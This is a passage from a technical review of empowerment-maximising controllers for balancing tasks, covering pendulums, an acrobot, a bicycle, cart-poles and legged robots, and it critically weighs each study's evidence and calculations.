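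### Computing empowerment from sampled outcomes

Sorting outcomes into bins becomes expensive with more state variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of bins. Jung and colleagues instead describe the outcome of each action sequence by a Gaussian distribution centred on the predicted end state. They then apply the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard way of finding channel capacity by repeated improvement, and estimate the integrals it needs from random samples (the Monte Carlo method). For one state and N action sequences, the program

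1. predicts the end state of every sequence and draws 200 random samples from the Gaussian around it,
2. calculates the probability density of every sample under every sequence, including those that did not produce it,
3. gives all sequences the same probability, p = 1/N,
4. computes a score d for each sequence, which measures how distinctive its outcomes are,
5. multiplies each sequence's probability by exp(d) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1,
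6. repeats steps 4 and 5 until the capacity estimate changes by less than 0.00001, or for at most 150 rounds.

The score of sequence ν is

d_ν = average over its samples x′ of ln [ p(x′ | a_ν) / Σ_i p_i · p(x′ | a_i) ],

and the capacity estimate is Σ p_ν d_ν. The numerator is the density of an outcome under the sequence that produced it, and the denominator is its density under the current mixture of all sequences. If many other sequences lead to the same place, the ratio is close to 1 and the score is close to zero.

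In the earlier example of 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome, the algorithm finds the optimal distribution in one round. Under equal probabilities, the odd action has a score of ln 100 and each of the others has a score of ln(1/0.99). Step 5 multiplies the odd action's probability of 0.01 by 100, which gives 1. The other 99 probabilities, each multiplied by 1/0.99, also add up to 1, so rescaling gives the odd action a probability of one half, which is optimal. With overlapping Gaussians, the algorithm needs more rounds.

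Most of the computation goes into comparing every sequence with every other. Step 2 requires 200 × N² densities, or about 3.1 million for the pendulum's 125 sequences, and the controller needs the empowerment of five candidate states before each action. Adding one more action per sequence would raise N to 625 and multiply the number of densities by 25. According to Salge and colleagues, all the applications that Jung and colleagues presented had to be computed off-line, so the method can't control a robot in real time.

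### Swinging up a pendulum with five torques

The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, which the simulation caps at 10 radians per second. The motor holds each torque for 0.2 seconds. The noise has a variance of 0.01 in each variable, or a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (almost 6 degrees) in angle and 0.1 radians per second in velocity. Two action sequences count as clearly different only if their end points are several standard deviations apart.

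Jung and colleagues give two versions of the list of torques. The one in the body of the paper is −5, −0.25, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 newton-metres, which is asymmetric and contains zero twice. The one in the appendix is −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5. The appendix is almost certainly right, because its five torques match their count of 5 × 5 × 5 sequences.

The pendulum started hanging at rest, and the controller maximised three-step empowerment for 20 seconds, or 100 decisions. The controller swung the pendulum up and kept it there. The paper says the agent balances the pendulum indefinitely, although the evidence ends at 20 seconds. The balancing must also be fairly coarse, because the smallest nonzero torque changes the velocity by about 0.5 radians per second over one 0.2-second step. The controller can therefore keep the rod near upright but cannot make the fine corrections needed to hold it still.

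### The comparison with dynamic programming

For comparison, Jung and colleagues computed the best possible behaviour for an explicit goal. The cost function, described earlier, is lowest for a controller that reaches upright as fast as possible and stays there. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, they could lay a grid over all its states and solve the problem by dynamic programming, a standard optimal-control method that works backwards from the goal.

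They conclude that empowerment produces "nearly the same behavior" as optimal control, and call this remarkable. The conclusion rests on phase plots, which trace the angle, velocity and torque under each controller from the same hanging start. They do not give the time that either controller took to reach the top, or the total cost of either run. (In their separate experiment with a learned model they do report costs, and the empowerment controller did somewhat worse than one trained on the cost itself.)

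Part of the similarity probably comes from the machine. An energy calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that without friction a steady torque of 5 newton-metres swings the hanging rod to about 65 degrees from the bottom. If the motor then reverses, it adds more than enough energy on the way back to carry the rod over the top. A quick swing-up therefore needs one reversal and some braking, and any controller that adds energy efficiently will produce a similar plot.

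The comparison still shows that the task needs little foresight, since the empowerment controller looked less than a second ahead. But the match is between two trajectories on one easy machine, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that maximising empowerment would not hold the rod at an angle other than upright, even where the motor could sustain it. They argue that upright is the most natural task to set when nobody has specified one.

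### A faster calculation and a sweep of its settings

Salge and colleagues replaced the sampling with the linear approximation and water-filling, which allow actions to take any value and remove the need to list action sequences. When there are only two channels, a formula gives the best division of power between them. The controller runs in real time when the matrix is worked out in advance from the equations.

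The simulation advances in steps of 0.01 seconds. At each step, the controller considers evenly spaced pushes, predicts the state each would lead to if held for half a second, and computes the empowerment of those states from a four-action matrix. It applies the push that leads to the highest empowerment for one step, then repeats the process. A controller that looked only one step ahead also produced a swing-up, but its trajectory had sharper turns.

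From the hanging position, the controller pumps energy into the swing and then brakes, so that the rod comes to rest at the top. The trajectory closely resembles the one the sampling method produces on the same pendulum. Empowerment in this landscape ranges only from about 0.20 to 0.33 bits, so even at the top the agent has the equivalent of fewer than 1.3 distinguishable outcomes. The controller still works because it uses only the ranking of states by empowerment.

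Because the calculation took so little computation, Salge and colleagues could test 225 combinations of settings, varying the length of the time steps in the empowerment calculation from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds and the power limit P from 0.1 to 1.5. Changing the power limit also changes the simulated machine, because it sets how hard the motor can push, while the time-step length affects only the controller's calculation. Each run started with the pendulum hanging down and ended with it at rest upright, still swinging, or still at the bottom.

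At every power level, the pendulum came to rest upright with at least one time-step length. The motor was therefore always strong enough, and the failures came from the empowerment landscape that the controller followed. With short time steps, the ridges of high empowerment that lead to the top fade. The pendulum may still build up enough energy, but without a ridge to guide its braking it can overshoot and go round in full circles. Whether it overshoots depends on how it reaches the top, which depends on the power. With very long time steps, the linear approximation deteriorates, and fine ripples appear in the landscape that seem to disrupt the controller. The ridge around the hanging position, described earlier, explains the cases in which the pendulum never left the bottom.

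The sweep kept the noise variance at 1. Power and noise enter the capacity formula only as a ratio, so quadrupling the noise variance changes the computed landscape exactly as dividing P by four does, but without weakening the motor. A designer can therefore alter the controller's behaviour by assuming different noise, without changing the machine.

The empowerment landscape also depends on sensor resolution. Salge and colleagues computed one-step landscapes with 36 bins for the angle and different numbers of bins for the speed. With no speed reading, the landscape was a simple wave that depended only on the angle. Two speed bins, one for each direction of motion, added some structure, and with 20 bins the landscape resembled the one from the sampling method. An agent that cannot sense its speed may therefore have an empowerment peak at the top but lack the ridges that would help it get there.

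### A weaker motor and a cart-pole that starts hanging

Tiomkin and colleagues limited the pendulum's motor to 1 newton-metre and used a horizon of 0.5 seconds, divided into millisecond steps, so each action sequence contains 500 torques. Even with five torque levels, the sampling method would have to compare 5⁵⁰⁰ sequences. The linear approximation needs only a matrix with two rows and 500 columns, which a computer handles easily.

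The controller pushed with its maximum torque at first, and the pendulum reached upright after about 13 seconds and stayed there. This time is plausible for such a weak motor. If the pendulum has a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre, a motor that always pushed in the direction of motion would need nine or ten swings, each lasting a little over a second. This swing-up is harder than the one with 5 newton-metres because the controller has to keep adding energy through many reversals while the top is still far beyond its horizon.

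Tiomkin and colleagues ran the same pendulum with the two relatives of empowerment mentioned earlier, one based on control Lyapunov exponents and the other on causal entropic forcing. Both brought the pendulum upright after about 10 seconds, so ordinary empowerment was the slowest of the three. The swing-up therefore doesn't depend on the exact definition of empowerment. All three quantities are higher in states that are more sensitive to the agent's actions, which fits the explanation that the pendulum swings up because the upright position is unstable.

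In the cart-pole simulation by Tiomkin and colleagues, the motor pushes only the cart, as in the 2008 experiment, but the pole starts hanging, so the controller has to swing it up as well as balance it. The force is at most 1 unit. The plotted run lasts 20 seconds and ends with the pole upright. Tiomkin and colleagues do not state the masses, the length of the pole or the horizon, so the difficulty of the task is hard to judge, but the run shows that a swing-up is possible when the controller can influence the pole only through the cart.

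### How far the results depend on an accurate model

In all these runs, the controller's predictions used nearly the same equations as the simulation. Salge and colleagues, for example, left a slight damping out of the empowerment calculation and used much longer time steps there than in the simulation, but the pendulum still came to rest upright with suitable settings.

They also tested a cruder model, in which they estimated the matrix by linear regression from 625 simulated action sequences for each starting state instead of deriving it from the equations. When the sequences covered five torque levels in every combination, the empowerment landscape closely resembled the exact one. When they drew the same number of sequences at random, the landscape became noisy. It still had low empowerment around the hanging position, which was enough for the pendulum to leave the bottom, but it lacked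 the finer detail needed for balancing, so in most cases the pendulum failed to stabilise at the top.

The successful runs show that empowerment is a sufficient objective for these two machines when the model is accurate and the settings are suitable. One clear success is enough to show this, because it refutes the idea that the designer must specify the upright position. The runs give much less evidence about how often the method works. The swing-ups all start from the same state, hanging at rest, and Jung and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues each plot one trajectory per controller. Repeating an almost deterministic simulation from that state would add little. Varying the starting state, noise level or horizon would reveal more, but among these experiments only the 225-setting sweep varied any such setting systematically. Salge and colleagues present the sweep's results as a map without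 totals, whereas work from 2026 reports success rates. Jung and colleagues also tuned the horizon by hand, so their pendulum run is weak evidence of how an untuned controller would perform.

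## Simulations with known equations: the double pendulum and the bicycle

A double pendulum and a bicycle are harder to balance than a single pendulum because the controller has to correct a fall indirectly. The double pendulum's motor can only bend it in the middle, and a cyclist recovers from a large lean by steering. Each machine has four state variables. Jung and colleagues simulated both with the sampling method they had used for the pendulum, and Tiomkin and colleagues later simulated a double pendulum with the linear approximation. In all these simulations, the controller again had the correct equations of motion.

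### Swinging an acrobot up into a handstand

The acrobot's state consists of the angle of the first link (the one hanging from the fixed joint), the angle of the second link relative to the first, and the rates at which these angles change. The run starts with both links hanging at rest.

Getting from there to a handstand raises the centre of the first link by 1 metre and the centre of the second by 3 metres, which takes 39.2 joules. The motor does at most 1 joule of work for each radian that the joint bends, so the joint must bend back and forth through at least 39 radians in total, or more than six full turns. A single pendulum with an equally weak motor needs about half as much rotation, and its motor turns the rod directly. When the acrobot's links are in line, any torque turns them in opposite directions, so the controller has to time its pushes to suit both links' motion.

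Jung and colleagues gave the controller three actions. Two apply the full torque of 1 newton-metre, one in each direction. The third, "balance", computes its torque from a formula that works only near the handstand. The acrobot required a deeper lookahead than the pendulum, so the controller considers sequences of five actions instead of three, which gives 3⁵ = 243 sequences for each candidate state. The noise has a variance of 0.01 in each of the four variables.

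In the 30-second run that Jung and colleagues plot, the acrobot swings up, approaches the handstand and stays there. Its empowerment sometimes drops between steps, but rises over the run and is highest in the handstand. The drops are consistent with greedy control, because the controller picks the best of three next states, which may all be worse than the current one. The plotted values lie between 2 and 3.5 nats, or about 7 to 33 effective outcomes.

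It is unclear how many seconds the five actions cover. The appendix gives a time step of 0.2 seconds for every machine, and each action lasts four simulation steps, so taken literally, the acrobot's horizon is 4 seconds. If the 0.2 seconds already includes the four steps, the horizon is 1 second. Jung and colleagues also give 0.01 seconds as an example of a simulation step, which would make the horizon 0.2 seconds. That is unlikely for the acrobot, because by a rough estimate the motor could then produce only about three distinguishable outcomes from the hanging position, fewer than any of the plotted values.

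### The balance action

Jung and colleagues added the balance action because holding a handstand requires torques between the two extremes. A counting argument, based on their equations but not in their paper, shows why two torques are too few. An acrobot near the handstand can fall in two independent ways. The motor holds each torque for 0.2 seconds, and in that time a small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.76 in one of them and 1.46 in the other. With each further step, any one sequence of torques keeps only about 39 per cent as many nearby starting states close to upright, while the number of possible sequences doubles. The share of starting states that at least one sequence can keep close to upright therefore shrinks by at least 22 per cent per step, and is at most about 0.2 per cent after 5 seconds. A motor that switched much faster could manage with two torques, by alternating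 them so quickly that their effects averaged out.

The formula for the balance action comes from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for holding a system near a chosen state. The designer first linearises the equations of motion around that state, which means replacing them with linear equations that are accurate for small deviations. The designer then chooses a cost that increases with the square of each deviation and with the square of the torque, and the method finds the feedback rule with the lowest total cost over time. Jung and colleagues linearised the acrobot at the handstand and gave all the squared terms equal weight. The resulting rule is

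u = 189.28 θ₁ + 47.46 θ₂ + 89.38 θ̇₁ + 29.19 θ̇₂,

where u is the torque, θ₁ is the first link's lean from vertical, θ₂ is the bend at the joint, and the dots mark their rates of change. The simulation cuts off any torque beyond 1 newton-metre in either direction.

This cut-off makes the rule useless far from the handstand. For a straight acrobot at rest, the rule reaches full torque at a lean of only 0.3 degrees. At larger leans, the balance action applies one of the two full torques, and Jung and colleagues note that this action could not swing the acrobot up from the hanging position.

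According to the linearised equations, no permitted sequence of torques can keep a straight acrobot from falling if it starts at rest and leans by more than about 0.9 degrees. The noise has a standard deviation of almost 6 degrees in each angle. It would have toppled the acrobot immediately if it had been applied to the simulated motion, so it must affect only the empowerment calculation.

The designers included a balance action, which is itself a controller for the target state. They computed its rule by minimising a cost function that is lowest at the handstand, the kind of task-specific score that empowerment is meant to replace. The empowerment-maximising controller does not use this function to choose between actions, but the function determines what the balance action does.

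The extra action also changes the empowerment landscape. Far from the handstand, it mostly duplicates one of the full torques, which leaves roughly 2⁵ = 32 sequences with different effects and limits empowerment to about 3.5 nats. Near the handstand, its effect is distinct, so all 243 sequences can have different effects and the limit rises to about 5.5 nats. This could make the peak at the handstand higher than the acrobot's physics alone would. Jung and colleagues do not report a landscape computed with only the two full torques, so the size of the extra action's contribution is unclear.

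The controller still had to bring the acrobot to the handstand and select the balance action there. Only the empowerment of the predicted next state favoured that action. Jung and colleagues mark when the controller first chose "balance" and the rule gave a torque between the extremes. They say that choosing only this action from then on would have been enough. The controller still chose a full torque at some later steps, and they rule out sampling error as the cause.

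The run is therefore good evidence that maximising empowerment can bring an acrobot into a handstand, but weaker evidence that it can keep the acrobot there, because the designers had already solved most of the balancing problem.

### A double pendulum without a balance action

Tiomkin and colleagues removed the ready-made controller. Their double pendulum has the same link masses, link lengths and torque limit as the acrobot, with a motor at the middle joint. The motor can apply any torque within that limit, so small corrections don't need a special action.

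| | Jung and colleagues | Tiomkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Full torque either way, or "balance" | Any torque up to 1 unit |
| Balancing rule supplied by the designer | Yes | No |
| Empowerment calculation | 243 sequences, random samples | Linear approximation |
| Horizon | 5 actions, probably 1 or 4 s | Not given |
| Length of record | 30 s | 30 s |
| Result | Swings up and holds a handstand | Both links upright by the end |

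The pendulum starts with both links hanging and ends with both upright. This suggests that Jung and colleagues needed the balance action because their list of torques was so coarse, and that empowerment does not require such an action. The two experiments also differ in how they calculate empowerment and perhaps in their horizons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the action list.

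The empowerment landscape depends on four state variables, so it can't be drawn as a single surface. Tiomkin and colleagues instead plot two-dimensional slices, each varying two variables while the other two stay at zero. One slice shows how empowerment depends on the two angular velocities when both angles are zero. They describe the landscape as more complex than the single pendulum's, but say that following the local gradient still leads to the maximum, where both links are upright. The slices alone can't establish this, because all four variables are usually nonzero at the same time during a swing-up. The simulated run is better evidence, since it shows one complete path from the bottom to the top.

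The controller might be unable to follow a path of rising empowerment, even if every such path led to the handstand. From a given state, the motor can change the next state along only one direction in the four-dimensional state space. Near the handstand, a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates the first link by about 0.68 radians per second squared and the bend by about 1.75 in the opposite direction, and the ratio is the same for every torque. If empowerment would rise most when the first link slowed down and the bend kept its speed, no available torque would produce that change. The reachable next states would then differ little in empowerment, while gravity and momentum carried the pendulum somewhere else.

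A single motor can still influence all four variables over time, because a change in speed becomes a change in angle, and gravity and inertia pass the effect from one link to the other. A planner could use this by accepting a worse state now to reach a better one later. Greedy control does not plan this way, which is why Tiomkin and colleagues found the successful balancing surprising.

The record also covers only a single run, so it shows that the method can work on a double pendulum but not how often. Later experiments from 2026 include failures on the same system. Tiomkin and colleagues consider greedy empowerment control unlikely to scale to systems as complex as humanoid robots. They propose combining empowerment with task-specific goals and a learned model, and expect it to be most useful in the early stages of learning.

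### Balancing a bicycle from 143 starting states

For the bicycle, Jung and colleagues systematically varied two of the four state variables at the start of each trial: the lean from vertical, or roll angle, and the roll rate. At each step the rider can

- shift the centre of mass 2 centimetres to the left,
- shift it 2 centimetres to the right,
- turn the handlebar to the left with a torque of 2 newton-metres,
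- turn it to the right with the same torque, or
- do nothing.

The rider cannot shift and steer at the same time. These actions come from *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), which introduced a reinforcement-learning method and tested it on tasks that included riding a bicycle to a target location.

In the model, gravity roughly doubles a small uncorrected lean every third of a second. The centre of mass is 94 centimetres above the ground, so a shift of 2 centimetres offsets a lean of only about 1.2 degrees. To recover from a larger lean, the rider has to turn the handlebar in the direction of the fall. The bicycle then curves, which brings the wheels back beneath the rider.

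As with the single pendulum, the controller compares 125 sequences of three actions. The horizon is 0.6 or 2.4 seconds, depending on how the time steps are interpreted, the same ambiguity as for the acrobot. The noise variance is 0.001 in each variable, a tenth of that for the acrobot. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees in each angle.

Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at roll angles from −10 to +10 degrees in steps of 2, and at roll rates from −30 to +30 degrees per second in steps of 5. This gives 11 × 13 = 143 combinations, all with the handlebar straight and still. They counted a trial as successful if the bicycle kept going for 20 seconds.

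A map of the results has roll angle on one axis and roll rate on the other, with a dot for each success and a star for each failure. The controller kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of starting states, although the number of successes is not reported. Another plot shows one successful trial in detail, in which the bicycle starts with a lean of 8 degrees and the controller brings all four variables close to zero.

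Jung and colleagues point out that many of the failures were physically unavoidable. A bicycle that leans far to the left and is rolling further left may fall before any action can take effect. At a lean of 10 degrees and an outward roll rate of 30 degrees per second, for instance, it passes the 12-degree limit in less than 0.07 seconds. A rough calculation from their equations suggests that at least 18 of the 143 starting states lead to a fall within 0.2 seconds whatever the rider does. Some slower falls must also be unavoidable, so the proportion of successes on the map would understate how well the controller performs when recovery is possible.

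One failure had a different cause. Starting upright, the controller saved the bicycle when it was tipping at 20 degrees per second to one side, but not when it was tipping equally fast to the other. The model is symmetric, so the two trials should have had the same result. Jung and colleagues traced the difference to sampling error in the empowerment estimates. When they repeated the experiment with more samples, the controller balanced the bicycle from both starting states. Both states are close to the boundary beyond which recovery is impossible, so a single poor choice can decide the outcome.

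The map covers many starting states, so it is stronger evidence of robustness than a single trajectory. It does not show how the controller would perform at other speeds, horizons or noise levels, or with the handlebar already turned at the start. The sampling failure shows that a numerical error in estimating empowerment can alone make the bicycle fall.

### How the coded fall shapes the landscape

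Once the simulated bicycle leans more than 12 degrees, it stays down and has zero empowerment. This limit is a modelling choice, since real cyclists can lean further in fast corners without falling.

Empowerment drops as the bicycle approaches the limit, because more action sequences lead to the same outcome. If the first of the three actions makes the bicycle fall before the second begins, the other two have no effect, so all 25 sequences that start with that action end the same way. If all five possible first actions cause an immediate fall, the 125 sequences lead to at most five different outcomes.

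The horizon determines how far from the limit this effect begins. If the rider does nothing, a bicycle with no initial roll rate falls within 0.6 seconds only if it starts leaning more than about 6 degrees, but within 2.4 seconds it falls from almost any lean. Steering hard to one side can also eventually make an upright bicycle fall, so with a long horizon the coded fall can affect empowerment everywhere. The controller's model predicts which action sequences end in a fall, so the controller can avoid falling without having experienced it.

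The coded fall is probably the main reason empowerment increases towards upright in this experiment. Gravity alone reduces empowerment only gradually as a pendulum leans away from upright. In the earlier worked example, a lean of 30 degrees reduced it by only 0.26 nats. The bicycle can lean by no more than 12 degrees, and gravity amplifies deviations by almost the same amount throughout that range, so without the limit, empowerment might be nearly constant around upright. Jung and colleagues did not test the bicycle with a different limit or with none, so their results do not separate the effect of the limit from that of gravity.

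The description of such tasks as keeping a system "alive" fits the bicycle better than the acrobot, because the acrobot, like the single pendulum, can recover from a fall.

### Balancing without choosing to travel

Jung and colleagues describe the bicycle's task as continuing to move forward, but their model moves the bicycle forward at a speed the rider cannot change. A bicycle that stays upright for a full 20-second trial therefore covers about 56 metres.

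The controller does not choose a destination either. The state does not include the bicycle's position or heading, so two action sequences that lead to different places but the same roll and handlebar motion count as having the same outcome. Riding in a straight line and riding in circles would give the same empowerment if the bicycle were equally easy to influence in both cases.

Sensing its position could change the agent's behaviour, because being able to reach more places would then increase its empowerment. If it could also choose its speed, it might ride faster, because the effect of steering on the lean grows with the square of the speed. Jung and colleagues did not simulate either version, so the experiment shows only that maximising empowerment can keep a moving bicycle upright.

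## Simulations in which the agent learns how the system moves

In the simulations described so far, the experimenters supplied the equations of motion, so the controller could calculate the result of any push before making it. Animals have no such equations, and engineers often know them only roughly for a real machine. Several groups have therefore let the agent learn a model of the system from its own movements and compute empowerment from that model. The agent can predict motion well only near states it has already visited, and errors in the model distort the empowerment values the agent uses to choose its actions.

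### Learning a pendulum's motion with Gaussian processes

Jung and colleagues repeated their pendulum experiment with the same horizon and noise settings, but without giving the controller a model. The controller recorded every state, torque and next state, and retrained its model every ten steps.

The model uses Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that predicts new values from recorded ones by assuming that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the best estimate and whose variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. The variance is small near recorded states and grows with distance from them. For example, if the pendulum has only swung near the bottom, the model predicts a narrow range of effects for a torque applied there and a wide range for one applied near the top.

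Jung and colleagues trained a separate Gaussian process for each combination of state variable and torque, so two variables and five torques required ten. The agent therefore learns nothing about one torque from experience with another. To predict three steps ahead, the program uses the mean of each one-step prediction as the input to the next. This ignores the accumulated uncertainty, which Jung and colleagues consider negligible over so few steps.

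A controller that always took the action with the highest computed empowerment might never try the actions that would correct a poor model. Jung and colleagues therefore added a bonus for uncertain predictions:

score = C + w · (ln 125 − C).

C is the computed empowerment of the predicted next state. The weight w ranges from 0 when the model's uncertainty is at its minimum to 1 when it is at its maximum. The controller compares 125 action sequences, so the maximum possible empowerment is ln 125, or about 4.83 nats. If C is 3 nats and w is 0.5, the score is about 3.91. A completely unfamiliar action scores 4.83 whatever its computed empowerment, so the controller chooses it over any familiar one.

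The pendulum first came close to upright after about 250 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The simulation reset it to the hanging position every 500 steps, and the pendulum's behaviour became steady after three of these episodes.

The bonus makes the first swing-up hard to interpret. The upper half of the circle is unfamiliar at the start, so a controller that only sought uncertain predictions might also have swung the pendulum up, but it would have had no reason to keep it there once the model was accurate. The bonus had almost disappeared by the time of the later balancing, so that balancing is better evidence for empowerment than the first swing-up.

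### A comparison with a reward-driven learner

For comparison, Jung and colleagues trained RMAX, a 2002 reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns a model but uses it to minimise an explicit cost. They reused the cost function from their dynamic-programming comparison. RMAX assigns unvisited states a higher value than the goal, so it explores almost everything before it concentrates on the task.

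RMAX instead used a grid, in which the agent learns the penalty and the transitions of each cell separately. Jung and colleagues explain that a Gaussian process would not have worked for the penalty, which is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around upright. A Gaussian process trained only on penalties of 1 would predict the same penalty everywhere with high confidence, so the agent would have little reason to look for the goal.

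| Learner | Combinations of cell and torque | Episodes until steady | Steps until steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, Gaussian processes | No grid | 3 | 1,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 25 | 3,125 | 23 | 11,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 50 | 12,500 | 60 | 30,000 |
| RMAX, grid of 75 | 28,125 | 117 | 58,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 100 | 50,000 | 165 | 82,500 |

The episode counts come from Jung and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The second column assumes that a grid of 25 has 25 cells along each axis. The paper describes it as a division into 25 cells, but exploring 100 cells in total would hardly take 82,500 steps.

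The empowerment learner was between 8 and 55 times faster than RMAX, depending on RMAX's grid. Refining the grid from 25 to 100 made RMAX seven times slower with the same objective, which shows that much of its delay came from its model. The empowerment learner's Gaussian process can generalise from one state to its neighbours, whereas RMAX has to try every torque in every cell. The experiment changed the objective and the model together, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from empowerment.

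A fairer test would give both learners Gaussian process models of the motion and the same bonus for uncertainty. The designer wrote the cost function and could supply it, so it would not have to be learned. Jung and colleagues did not run this comparison.

After learning, the empowerment controller did somewhat worse than RMAX. Jung and colleagues give the results as "about 56 versus 78" without saying clearly which number belongs to which controller. The word order suggests 56 for empowerment, but if the numbers are total penalties per episode, lower is better and 78 should be the empowerment result. In that case, the empowerment controller spends about 22 more steps of each 500-step episode away from the target than RMAX does, or a little over 4 seconds.

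### Estimating empowerment by inferring the action

The Gaussian-process controller still has to list every action sequence and compare them all. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this enumeration with neural networks. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be measured by how much one can infer about an action sequence from its outcome. Their method trains a network, the decoder, to infer the action sequence from the states before and after it.

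If p(a) is the distribution from which the agent draws its actions, and q(a | x, x′) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the action that the agent really took, then

I(A; X′ | x) ≥ average of [ ln q(a | x, x′) − ln p(a) ].

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the true mutual information, and equals it when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Training raises the bound by improving the decoder and by shifting p(a) towards actions that the decoder can distinguish. The calculation needs only recorded actions and outcomes, so the agent doesn't need a model of the dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende also limit the randomness of the actions, because otherwise the best distribution could spread indefinitely. This limit plays a similar role to the power limit in the linear calculation.

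An imperfect decoder can make the bound rank states in the wrong order, which matters for balancing because a controller that moves towards higher estimated empowerment depends on that ranking. Suppose a state has four equally likely actions with four distinct outcomes. Its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the decoder assigns only 70 per cent probability to the correct action, the estimate is ln(0.7/0.25), or 1.03 nats. A state with only three distinct outcomes and a perfect decoder would have an estimate of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and so appear better.

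### Balls in a box and a two-legged robot

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, used the same bound with a differentiable model of the dynamics, which means the program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the next state. It can then adjust the networks directly to raise the bound.

These simulations also replaced greedy control with a policy, a further network trained to choose actions that maximise the sum of empowerment over a whole sequence of states. The policy can therefore pass through states of low empowerment to reach states where it is higher, so its success does not show that a greedy controller would find a path to the top. Once trained, the policy does not need to compute empowerment, which makes it fast enough for real-time control. The training objective also includes a term that keeps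 the policy's actions close to a standard random distribution, which is meant to prevent the policy from getting stuck early.

For their pendulum experiment, Karl and colleagues supplied the equations of motion instead of learning a model, and trained only the estimator and the policy. The policy swung the pendulum up from rest and balanced it. Computed empowerment was high for low speed at the top and for almost maximum speed on the way there.

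It is unclear why that landscape peaks at upright. The landscape adds up one-step empowerment along the policy's path, with steps of 0.05 seconds. In the printed equations, a given torque changes the next angle and velocity by the same amount in every state unless the pendulum reaches its speed limit, so exact one-step empowerment would be no higher at upright than at hanging. The equations also contain no noise, so with continuous torques the exact value would be infinite everywhere. The peak probably depends on the limited precision of the networks or on details missing from the paper. A second landscape, computed with five-step empowerment, has a similar peak that is easier to explain, because over five steps gravity has time to amplify the effects of the earlier torques.

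The other experiments used learned dynamics. The program first trained a network on recorded sensor readings and actions. The network learned to summarise the readings as a hidden state and to predict how that state changes.

In the simplest simulation, the agent moves a ball around a closed box. The walls absorb any push towards them, so the agent can produce fewer distinguishable outcomes when the ball is at a wall. The trained policy moved the ball to the middle but did not steer it to any particular position among those too far from a wall to reach one within the horizon. Under random actions, the ball tended to get stuck at the walls.

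Karl and colleagues then put four balls into one box, each with its own controller. Each ball sensed its position and speed and took 40 laser measurements of the distance to surrounding objects. The balls again avoided the walls, but they also moved closer together without colliding. Laser readings change more when another ball is near, so each ball could affect its own sensors more by staying close to the others. The attraction came from the choice of sensor, since a ball that sensed only its own position would not have gained this influence by approaching the others.

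The last experiment is the closest to a balancing task. A simulated robot with two jointed legs received 24 measurements, including the state of its legs and contact with the ground, and controlled four joint torques. The simulator's usual reward favours forward movement and penalises falling, tilting the head and using too much torque. Karl and colleagues removed that reward, and the robot still learned to keep its balance. They explain this by noting that a robot that has tripped can still move its legs but affects little else.

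This result goes well beyond balancing a pendulum, since the agent was given neither the equations of motion nor a reward. But the evidence is a series of snapshots of the robot balancing. Karl and colleagues do not report how long it stayed up, how often it fell, or whether repeated training runs succeeded.

### Learning the sensitivity matrix from samples

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, went back to the linear approximation. The earlier calculation derived the sensitivity matrix, which converts small actions into changes in the final state, from known equations. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to output this matrix for any starting state. Their method, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment or Latent-GCE, repeats four steps:

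1. The agent follows its current policy while the program records starting states, action sequences and final states.
2. The program adjusts the network so that its matrix, multiplied by the actions, predicts the recorded final states.
3. It splits the matrix into independent channels and computes empowerment by water-filling.
4. It passes the empowerment of the visited states as a reward to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves the policy.

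Like the policy of Karl and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues' policy maximises accumulated empowerment, so it is not greedy. Their method also does not use the decoder or its bound. They call their estimator unbiased, but it relies on a learned approximation of the channel, so the estimate can be wrong where that approximation fits the motion poorly.

On the pendulum, the empowerment landscape settled during the first 10 training rounds of 20,000 steps each, so the agent had a usable landscape after about 200,000 steps. The policy settled between rounds 10 and 50, and the agent needed about a million steps to learn to exploit the landscape fully. Jung and colleagues' learner needed at most 1,500 steps, although each step probably lasted longer. Gaussian processes learn well from little data on a system with two variables, while neural networks need far more data but can handle much larger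 inputs.

Zhao and colleagues also trained an agent to swing up a cart-pole on a track of limited length. They compared three rewards:

- empowerment,
- a "dense" reward of −θ², where θ is the pole's angle from upright, so that every improvement counts,
- a "sparse" reward of 1 when the pole is within 18 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise.

The measure of success was the average squared angle from upright, which is exactly what the dense reward trains an agent to minimise. The agent trained on empowerment still ended up performing similarly to the others, and it learned about as fast as the one with the dense reward. This comparison is more informative than the one with RMAX because the dense reward gives guidance everywhere. However, it covers only one machine, and the measure ignores how the cart moves.

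In a harder test, the agent had to balance the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an empowerment horizon of 64 steps. The trained policy kept the robot's torso at about standing height through a 200-step episode, while random actions made the robot fall. This shows that the method can work on a machine with more joints, but random actions are a weak baseline, so it doesn't show how well the method compares with a reward for standing.

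### Swinging up a pendulum from images

A pendulum's angle and velocity describe its state completely. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent 64 × 64 pixel images instead of these two numbers. A single image doesn't show velocity, so they combined two consecutive frames.

Latent-GCE first compresses the images into a short list of numbers, because a small turn of the rod changes many pixels abruptly and fitting a linear channel to thousands of them would not work. The program is trained to reconstruct the original images from the list, and to predict the list for the final image by multiplying a matrix by a similarly compressed action sequence. Zhao and colleagues checked the predictions by turning them back into images. When the rod started upright, these images matched the true ones for clockwise torque, anticlockwise torque and no torque.

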